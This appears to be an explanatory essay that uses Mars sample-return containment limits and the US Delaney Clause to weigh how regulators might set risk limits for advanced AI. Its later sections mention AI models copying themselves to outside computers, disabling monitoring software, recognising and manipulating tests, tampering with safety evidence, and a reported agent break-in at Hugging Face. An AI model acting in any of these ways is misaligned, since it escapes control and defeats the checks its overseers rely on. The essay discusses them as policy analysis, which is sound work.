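Space agencies have set a limit on the risk from Martian samples before bringing any to Earth, much as Kent wanted physicists to do for risky experiments. The European Space Agency (ESA) allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a single unsterilised particle from Mars escapes into Earth's environment within 100 years after the samples leave Mars.

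A sample from Mars could contain living organisms that cause disease or crowd out life on Earth. Most scientists who have studied the question think this very unlikely, but they can't rule it out or calculate its probability, because nobody knows whether Mars has life. The probability that AI will cause human extinction can't be calculated either, which makes the risk from Mars samples a closer comparison in this respect than the risk from particle colliders.

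### From a treaty to a number

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 100 countries have joined, requires them to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter. The treaty calls for "appropriate measures" but does not define them.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, fills that gap with a policy that is not legally binding, although ESA requires its own missions to comply. COSPAR's (2024) version also cites the treaty's article on governments' responsibility for private missions. Samples from Mars belong to the strictest category, "restricted Earth return", for which COSPAR (2021) requires "the absolute prohibition of destructive impact upon return" and containment of all unsterilised material and any hardware that touched the planet. Reviewers must approve the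 mission before it leaves Earth, before it leaves Mars and before it commits to re-entry. Scientists may distribute unsterilised pieces only after testing for life and biological hazards.

No capsule is certain to land intact, so engineers also need a probability to design for. In 1999 John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer, set it at one in a million. ESA later asked for a review of this limit, and the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) traces the figure to a 1973 American notice, which called such a risk "essentially zero". The figure then spread to other fields without much expert debate, and the reviewers found it "almost impossible" to justify. Rummel chose it because the public and governments already accepted it, and because it was strict enough to show early on what containment would cost. The reviewers, who included Rummel,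 kept the limit.

The same number limits very different things:

| Field | Event with a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|
| Food from animals given cancer-causing compounds (US) | One consumer develops cancer, over a lifetime |
| Surgical instruments | A living microbe remains on an instrument after sterilisation |
| Future nuclear plants | A large radioactive release, per reactor per year |
| Samples from Mars | One unsterilised particle escapes, over 100 years |

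A limit on one consumer's risk of cancer is a poor guide to a danger that might affect the whole planet. The limit for surgical instruments is a better precedent, because hospitals also limit the chance of an event without knowing what harm it would do. But American health officials call that limit "strictly arbitrary" too.

### Why the particle shrank

Rummel's original rule covered particles at least 0.2 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Laboratories used filters with pores of that size to sterilise liquids, and a 1999 workshop put the smallest free-living cell at about 0.25 micrometres.

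Biologists then found smaller ones. One common sea microbe can be only 0.12 micrometres wide, and some bacteria from Greenland ice grew after passing through a 0.1-micrometre filter. The reviewers also decided to count viruses, the smallest of which measures 0.017 micrometres, and virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes. They therefore lowered the size limit to 0.01 micrometres. A mission that can't meet this limit at reasonable cost may ask independent experts to approve one of up to 0.05 micrometres. The release of anything larger is "not acceptable under any circumstance".

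In practice, that phrase means that no mission can negotiate a looser size limit. The probability limit for releasing a larger particle is still one in a million rather than zero, because no container can guarantee that none will escape.

The reviewers explicitly rejected a standard of zero. They judged the potential for large-scale harm to be low but "not demonstrably zero". They considered a version of the precautionary principle that bans an activity unless its proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk. Nobody could show this for Martian samples, so the rule "would simply lead to the cancellation" of the mission. The reviewers instead recommended using the best available technology, with the one-in-a-million limit as a minimum standard.

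Having to cancel the mission is an objection only for people who want it to fly. The reviewers wanted it to fly and expected great scientific benefits from it. Someone who cared less about Martian geology could accept all their reasoning and still favor cancelling the mission.

### A limit on release, not on catastrophe

The reviewers stress that their limit is not an acceptable level of risk. A particle that escapes does no harm unless it carries a living organism, and that organism would have to survive on Earth, reproduce, spread, and then either cause disease or displace other species. So

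P(catastrophe) = P(release) × P(catastrophe if released),

and the rule limits only the first factor. If one release in 10,000 led to a global catastrophe, to pick a number purely for illustration, the rule would keep the chance of catastrophe below one in 10 billion. The true second factor is unknown.

The limit is fairly strict even if every release would cause human extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of release over 100 years would then mean an average extinction risk of one in 100 million per year, which is the looser end of Stuart Russell's range. The risk would meet Kent's limit of one in a quadrillion per year only if fewer than one release in ten million ended humanity.

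The second factor is probably small. A Martian microbe would come from a cold, dry place with almost no oxygen, and oxygen is poisonous to organisms without defences against it. Germs that infect people have to grow at 37°C, and most have evolved alongside animal hosts, which Mars lacks. Leaks of known diseases also often cause few infections. In simulations for a laboratory in Boston, a person with the SARS virus infected nobody else in 62% of runs and started an outbreak of at least 1,000 cases in only 0.2%.

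A small release can have huge effects if an organism finds suitable hosts. In 1952, somebody released the myxoma virus on a single estate in France, and within two years it had killed 90% of the country's wild rabbits. The biologist Joshua Lederberg thought that theory could not settle whether a Martian organism could infect people, because a Martian parasite would not be adapted to us, but our immune systems would not be equipped to fight it either.

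### How engineers try to show compliance

Engineers assess whether a mission meets a one-in-a-million limit by estimating the failure rate of each part and combining the results. They can't test the limit by flying missions, because that would take about three million returns without a leak, by the same statistical rule that applies to harmless model releases.

Mission designers start by trying to "break the chain of contact" with Mars. The spacecraft has to seal the samples in a container and keep Martian dust off every surface that will reach Earth, or sterilise those surfaces on the way. Suppose a container has two seals, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both seals fail one time in a million, which just meets the limit. But a hard landing could break both. If the second seal fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the chance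 of a leak is one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

Checking the seals is also difficult. The European Science Foundation warns that sensors are often less reliable than the equipment they monitor, and that a tiny meteoroid could pierce the container on the way home. Sterilisation is hard to verify too. Technicians usually test it by trying to grow any survivors, but most living microbes don't grow in a laboratory. If Martian life had a different chemistry, scientists might not know how to kill or even detect it.

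After landing, the samples go to a laboratory with the strictest level of containment, the kind used for Ebola. The reviewers thought a release was most likely there, through human error or a deliberate act. Failure rates are much harder to establish for people than for seals, and a laboratory may keep the samples for decades.

### Apollo's quarantine

When Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA quarantined the astronauts, their rocks and their equipment to try to contain any alien microbes. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that Dagomar Degroot, a historian at Georgetown University, found that few people had realised how inadequate these precautions were.

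According to IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*, the Apollo 11 capsule vented air as it came down, and the crew then opened it in the Pacific. Either could have released microbes before the quarantine had properly begun. The receiving laboratory also had breaches. Degroot concludes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

Apollo would therefore have failed the Mars rule, since lunar material very probably escaped. No harm followed because the Moon had no life, so the second factor in the formula was zero. A robotic mission should contain its samples better, because it has no crew who need fresh air and a quick way out. But it will still depend on laboratory staff, and Apollo is a reason to distrust any estimate that assumes they will follow the plan.

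### Too risky, or already happening?

Some critics think the rule is too weak. The International Committee Against Mars Sample Return, a small campaign group, accepts that the danger is probably low but doesn't trust the proposed containment. A newer proposal would send the samples to a laboratory on the Moon first. According to EarthSky, this would keep them physically separate from Earth's biosphere until scientists knew whether they were dangerous. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a campaign for the proposal by a specialist in invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist.

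A lunar laboratory would make a leak much less serious. But if people worked there, they would eventually come home, and NASA would face the Apollo problem again. Using robots instead could avoid this, but they would do fewer of the experiments that justify bringing the samples back.

Other critics consider the precautions excessive. Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, argues that rocks blasted off Mars by asteroid impacts have been landing on Earth throughout its history. Scientists have collected more than 50 of these meteorites. In his view, if Martian microbes could survive the trip and cause a disaster, they would have done so already.

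This argument resembles the one that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon, and it has a similar gap. Most Martian meteorites found so far were thrown off the planet by a violent impact and then spent roughly a million years or more exposed to radiation in space. A spacecraft would deliver its samples within months and protect them from heat and shock, so an organism that could never survive the trip in a meteorite might easily survive this one. Earlier arrivals also may not have been harmless, since the European Science Foundation says natural exchanges of microbes could have affected evolution on one planet or the other.

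Meteorites could also be a reason for more concern about the samples. If they carried life between the planets, Martian organisms may be distant relatives of ours, and the reviewers expect the danger of disease to be greatest if Martian life has a biochemistry similar to that of life on Earth.

Meteorites from Mars lower the estimated risk somewhat, because they show that contact with Martian rock is not dangerous in itself, but they don't justify dropping containment for the returned samples.

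### Who will bring the first samples home?

In late 2026 the Perseverance rover was still collecting samples on Mars, but NASA had no approved mission to fetch them because of the cost. *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026) gives the last estimate for the old plan as about $11 billion, with the samples arriving in 2040. Congress ended its support in January 2026, according to *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* (Brown, 2026). *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that a NASA team will spend 2027 looking for a cheaper approach.

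China's Tianwen-3 mission will probably be the first to bring samples back from Mars. It should launch around 2028 and return about 500 grams of material around 2031. Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) says that the laboratory, in Hefei, will sterilise, open and process samples and assess their biological risks. A Chinese official confirmed that the mission will follow COSPAR's policy, but the announcement doesn't give a maximum probability of release.

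Tianwen-3's main aim is to find signs of life. According to Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026), scientists are choosing a landing site partly for its past habitability, and such sites are where the precautions are most likely to matter.

*2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) reports that another review found ESA's limit of one in a million "still adequate", though the reviewers call the figure "a practical convention" and suspect that recent pandemics have changed what the public will accept. They think Perseverance is very unlikely to have collected anything alive, because it can't drill deep enough to reach material shielded from cosmic radiation. That is less reassuring for Tianwen-3, which will drill beneath the surface (Deng, 2026, *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces*). The reviewers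 want the limit re-evaluated immediately if anyone confirms a sign of life on Mars before the samples come back.

### Could AI have a release limit?

A rule of this kind needs a clearly defined release, a barrier that prevents it, and a way to measure how often the barrier fails. It doesn't need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. That would be a great advantage for AI, where there is no agreed estimate.

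The closest equivalent to an escaped particle is a model that copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. This is a definite event that inspectors could look for. But a Martian microbe has to escape to do any damage, whereas an AI could do harm through its users while still on its developer's computers. Companies also release models deliberately to make money from customers. A Mars-style rule would have to keep a new model contained until tests showed that it was harmless, and a clever model might fool the testers.

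Developers can build barriers, such as computers with no internet connection, but somebody still has to read what the model writes, so no barrier is complete. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that present controls on AI fail far more often than one time in a million.

The hardest part is measuring how often containment fails. Engineers can drop a seal 1,000 times and count the failures, because the rocks inside a container don't search for weak points. An AI might, so developers who counted escapes and attempted escapes couldn't assume the same rate for their next model.

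The European Science Foundation said that if existing technology can't meet the limit, engineers must develop technology that can. Until then, the samples stay on Mars. Under the same rule, a company couldn't build a superintelligence until it could show that its barrier would hold one.

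## Could a regulator enforce a zero standard?

American law has banned cancer-causing food additives outright since 1958, and officials have enforced the ban even against dyes they considered safe. They can enforce it because it depends on whether a substance causes cancer in a test, not on how likely it is to harm anyone. A regulator could enforce a similar rule for AI based on test results, but not a limit of zero on the probability of extinction, because no test could show that a model met it.

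### The Delaney Clause

The ban is called the Delaney Clause, after the congressman James Delaney. Under the U.S. Code (2013), no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or if any other appropriate safety test shows that it induces cancer. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colourings in 1960.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge whether a test was sound and whether the substance caused the tumours. If the substance did cause them, the additive is illegal, however little people eat and however small the risk. But for other kinds of harm, the FDA can approve a colouring if it is reasonably certain that normal use won't hurt anyone.

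In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception for two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated that the lifetime cancer risk to people was no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. The FDA argued that any lifetime risk below one in a million was de minimis, and approved both. The consumer group Public Citizen sued the agency.

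Writing for the court in *Public Citizen v. Young*, Williams (1987) agreed that the risks were trivial. By one estimate, eating one peanut containing as much mould toxin as the FDA allows every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of liver cancer, 19,000 times the risk from the orange dye. Williams also saw that the clause could make people less safe. A company barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of poisoning people in some other way. The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had written a rigid rule and only Congress could relax it.

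The FDA had also argued that a substance does not legally "induce cancer" if its risk to people is trivial, even if it causes cancer in rats. Williams rejected this too, because it would have let officials decide whether the ban applied by considering the size of the risk, which Congress had told them to ignore.

The ruling covered only colourings, but in 1992 another appeals court read the original clause just as strictly in a case about pesticides. Congress moved pesticide residues to a different standard in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, and left the clause in force for other food additives.

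In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to withdraw its approval of Red No. 3, a food colouring that causes thyroid tumours in male rats at high doses. According to the order in the Federal Register (2025), the tumours come from a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs found no cancer. Even the heaviest consumers take in less than a hundredth of the dose that did not harm the rats' thyroids. The FDA concluded that Red No. 3 met the ordinary safety standard, but that the clause required a ban "regardless of the probability, or risk, of cancer". The order gives food companies until 15 January 2027 to stop using it, and drug companies about a year longer.

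Enforcement was also slow. The FDA had accepted the evidence from rats by 1990, when it stopped allowing Red No. 3 in cosmetics. But the dye had a separate, permanent approval for use in food, which the FDA did not revoke for another 35 years.

The Delaney Clause therefore applies zero tolerance to a test result rather than to a risk. The FDA can enforce it without measuring a probability or showing that an approved additive has no chance of causing cancer. One drawback is that the ban widens as scientists test more substances, even if people are in no more danger. The cosmetics industry told the court that in 1958 scientists knew of four substances that cause cancer in people, and that by 1978 they knew of 37, along with more than 500 that cause it in animals. *Food Additive Reform*, an article from the Food and Drug Law Institute, describes how the clause forced the FDA to ban a group of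 artificial flavours that the agency's own assessments had found harmless.

### A Delaney Clause for AI

Congress had some good reasons for accepting such a blunt rule. Arthur Flemming, then the health secretary, testified that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance, so officials had no basis for setting a limit. He promised to ask Congress for the power to set limits once scientists knew how to establish a safe dose. Colourings also seemed dispensable, and Delaney said they had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal".

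Flemming's argument fits AI well, because nobody knows how capable a model can safely become if its goals might be hostile. It also resembles PauseAI's demand for a ban until somebody knows how to build safe AI. The argument about eye appeal doesn't apply, since AI might cure diseases, and people would lose far more from a mistaken ban on AI than from a mistaken ban on a lipstick color.

A Delaney Clause for AI would need a trigger. Inspectors couldn't use human extinction itself, so they would need a stand-in, just as rats stand in for people in tests of food additives. The trigger might be a model copying itself to outside computers during a test, or disabling the software that was monitoring it. The regulator would then ban the model without estimating how likely it was to kill everyone. A single valid positive result would outweigh any number of negative ones, as happened with Red No.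 3.

Such a rule would stop a developer from releasing a model that had visibly misbehaved, but it could miss the most dangerous models. A capable AI might realise it was being tested and behave well until its release, while a rat in a toxicology test can't hide its tumours. The rule would also ban some harmless models, because a model would be illegal even if it misbehaved only in extreme situations. AI testers create such situations to bring out rare behaviour, much as toxicologists give rats enormous doses because they have few animals and little time.

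Lawyers would argue about what the ban covered. In 1984 a federal court let the FDA approve a green dye that contained a cancer-causing impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. A company whose model failed a test could retrain it slightly and submit it as a new product. The regulator could require another test, but the retraining might have taught the model to pass without making it safer.

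### Three kinds of rule

Most campaigners want more than a Delaney Clause, because they would ban superintelligence before anyone had found a fault in a particular system. Lawmakers could write such a ban in at least three ways.

| Rule | What the regulator would check | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban until stated conditions are met | Whether anyone is building the banned system | Scientists, voters or legislators, depending on the conditions |
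| Requirement to prove safety | The developer's argument and evidence | The regulator or independent reviewers |
| Numerical limit | An estimate of the probability of extinction | Legislators for the limit, experts for the estimate |

A ban is the easiest zero standard to enforce. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, for example, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support and a scientific consensus on safety. Inspectors would only have to find out whether someone was building a superintelligence, without judging whether it was safe.

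Regulators can't measure the intelligence of a system that doesn't exist yet, so they would probably go by the computing power used to train it. Limits based on computing power can quickly become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice for AI companies, assumed that the rules for such models would apply to between five and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. A fixed threshold could also become too loose, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computing power.

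Requiring developers to prove safety makes reviewers' job much harder, because they have to judge arguments about a system that its developer understands better than they do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a version of such a requirement, in which third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough. Reviewers who can judge such arguments well are scarce. The experts behind the EU code urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as Britain's AI Security Institute does, with headhunters and salaries that are unusually high for government.

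A numerical limit, such as Stuart Russell's one in 100 million per year, looks the most objective of the three, but the AI risk estimate compared with it would consist almost entirely of assumptions. Whoever chose them would in effect decide whether the model passed. Scientists had to fill gaps in the data with assumptions even for the two cosmetic dyes, which they could give to animals in measured doses, and Williams observed that choosing among such assumptions is partly a matter of policy.

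### Why testing can't show a very low risk

To check by testing that a model meets Russell's limit of a one in 100 million risk per year, a regulator would need about 300 million year-long trials. This is because being 95% confident that a risk is below *p* takes about 3/*p* independent trials without a failure. Running a thousand copies of the model at once, the regulator would need about 300,000 years.

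Shorter trials, such as single conversations, don't help. A popular chatbot may well get through 300 million conversations in a few days, but at a billion conversations a day, a risk of one in 100 million per conversation would mean ten catastrophes a day. To keep the yearly risk within Russell's limit, the risk per conversation would have to be below about one in 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and the number of trials needed would grow in proportion.

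The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. Testers cannot give a model a real chance to take over the world to see what it would do.

An AI that behaves differently when tested is a worse problem, because more trials don't solve it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is hostile and clever enough to recognise every test. After 300 million clean results, the chance is still 1%, since such a model would pass every test just as a harmless one would. Anthropic acknowledges that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, in which case reviewers would have to consider whether the systems had tampered with the evidence.

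Aviation standards require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight-hours. Confirming that rate by flying would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one plane, so engineers estimate it from the failure rates of individual parts, as they do for Mars missions. They also add backups so that no single failure can bring the plane down.

The limit itself came from a rough calculation. Regulators began with about one serious accident per million flight-hours and blamed a tenth of those on faulty systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the total:

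10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour.

So the limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. For an AI that ran continuously, a limit of one in a billion per hour would be about one in 114,000 per year, nearly 900 times looser than Russell's limit.

Software doesn't wear out as a hydraulic pump does, so aviation regulators check how rigorously engineers specified, wrote and tested it instead of asking for its failure rate. That approach is hard to apply to modern AI because nobody wrote the part of the system that determines its behaviour.

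### Could mathematics prove that an AI is safe?

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that computers should run a powerful AI only if it came with a mathematical proof that it obeyed certain safety rules. An untrusted AI could write the proof, because a short, trusted program would check every step, and even a hostile superintelligence can't prove something false. Proving anything useful about the billions of raw numbers in a neural network is very hard, so they hoped AI tools would extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They also wanted chips that would run only programs with a valid proof.

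David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, published a more general scheme in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of the world in which the AI will act, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI will meet the specification, provided the model is right. It could also prove that the probability of harm is below some figure, so a regulator that set a numerical limit could in principle use the scheme.

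Critics object mainly to the model of the world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can describe something like a human body precisely enough, or measure its present state in enough detail, to prove strong claims about what will happen to it. A proof that an AI's advice on virology would never contribute to a pandemic would also have to cover the behaviour of laboratories and terrorists. The specification is difficult too, because an AI that locked everyone indoors for ever might satisfy a rule against killing people.

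Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for many ways the world might work, and a simpler backup system can take over if events start to depart from the model. This is promising for a narrow job such as balancing an electricity grid, but much less so for a general assistant that answers questions about anything.

The limits of such proofs are already known from ordinary software. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, did exactly what its specification required. The proof assumed that the processor worked as its makers described, so it offered no protection against Meltdown, a hardware flaw revealed in 2018 that let programs on many computers read memory they were not supposed to access.

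In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of mathematical results. This progress helps with Dalrymple's verifier but does little to help with the model of the world. Mathematicians can state even a very hard conjecture exactly, in terms whose meaning they have long agreed on, but nobody can state "this AI will not cause human extinction" in that way.

Proofs should help most with small, exact claims, for example that a chip runs only approved programs or that a sealed computer has a single channel to the outside. A regulator could demand such proofs for the barrier around an AI, much as the rule for Mars samples limits the chance of a release. The regulator would still have to trust the hardware and the people who read what the AI writes.

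Matthew Barnett, an opponent of long pauses, argued in 2023 that a strict demand for proof would keep advanced AI illegal for a very long time. The main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination. Without an extraordinary breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work internally, Barnett did not expect anyone to prove a new one safe within six months, and doubted anyone could within decades, or perhaps even centuries. A temporary ban would then continue by default. Barnett cites Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later closed every plant.

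Nobody knows whether Barnett's timescale is right, but AI that is better at proving theorems would not remove the difficulty, because the ability to prove theorems doesn't reveal another AI's goals. Stop AI would welcome this conclusion, since it expects no proof and wants a permanent ban. The conclusion is more awkward for PauseAI, whose supporters may take "until we know how to build provably safe AI" to mean a few years. A law could avoid some of the confusion by stating what evidence would be enough to lift the ban and requiring legislators to vote on it again at fixed intervals.

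### What the EU and the companies accept now

The EU regulates the most capable models but lets their makers choose how much risk to accept. Companies can use its voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it promise the European Commission that they will set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and use them to decide whether to proceed with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must set measurable levels in advance, so a company can't quietly raise its tolerance when a product is ready to launch. But two companies could still sign the same code and accept very different risks.

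California law takes a similar approach, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and setting fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own promises. It isn't clear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which first appeared in December 2025.

That evaluation graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, and the scores measure companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practice. SaferAI, which produced the evaluation, had also helped to write the third-placed framework,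 from the Emirati company G42.

Even so, the frameworks are weakest on loss of control, the danger that worries campaigners most. The median score for measures against it was 6%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. xAI's framework sets a threshold for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned AI, saying its work on them was still exploratory. In aviation, by contrast, manufacturers don't choose their own limit, and they can't put an airliner into service until a regulator has certified it.

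Anthropic has weakened its safety commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Under the version in force since July 2026, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to proceed, and the company publishes its reasons for believing that the benefits justify the risks. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors.

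Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a reasonable worry about a voluntary promise, but it is also a good argument for a law that binds every developer, which would stop domestic rivals from moving ahead with weaker precautions. Foreign rivals could still do so, which is why Anthropic wants governments to agree on common standards of evidence.
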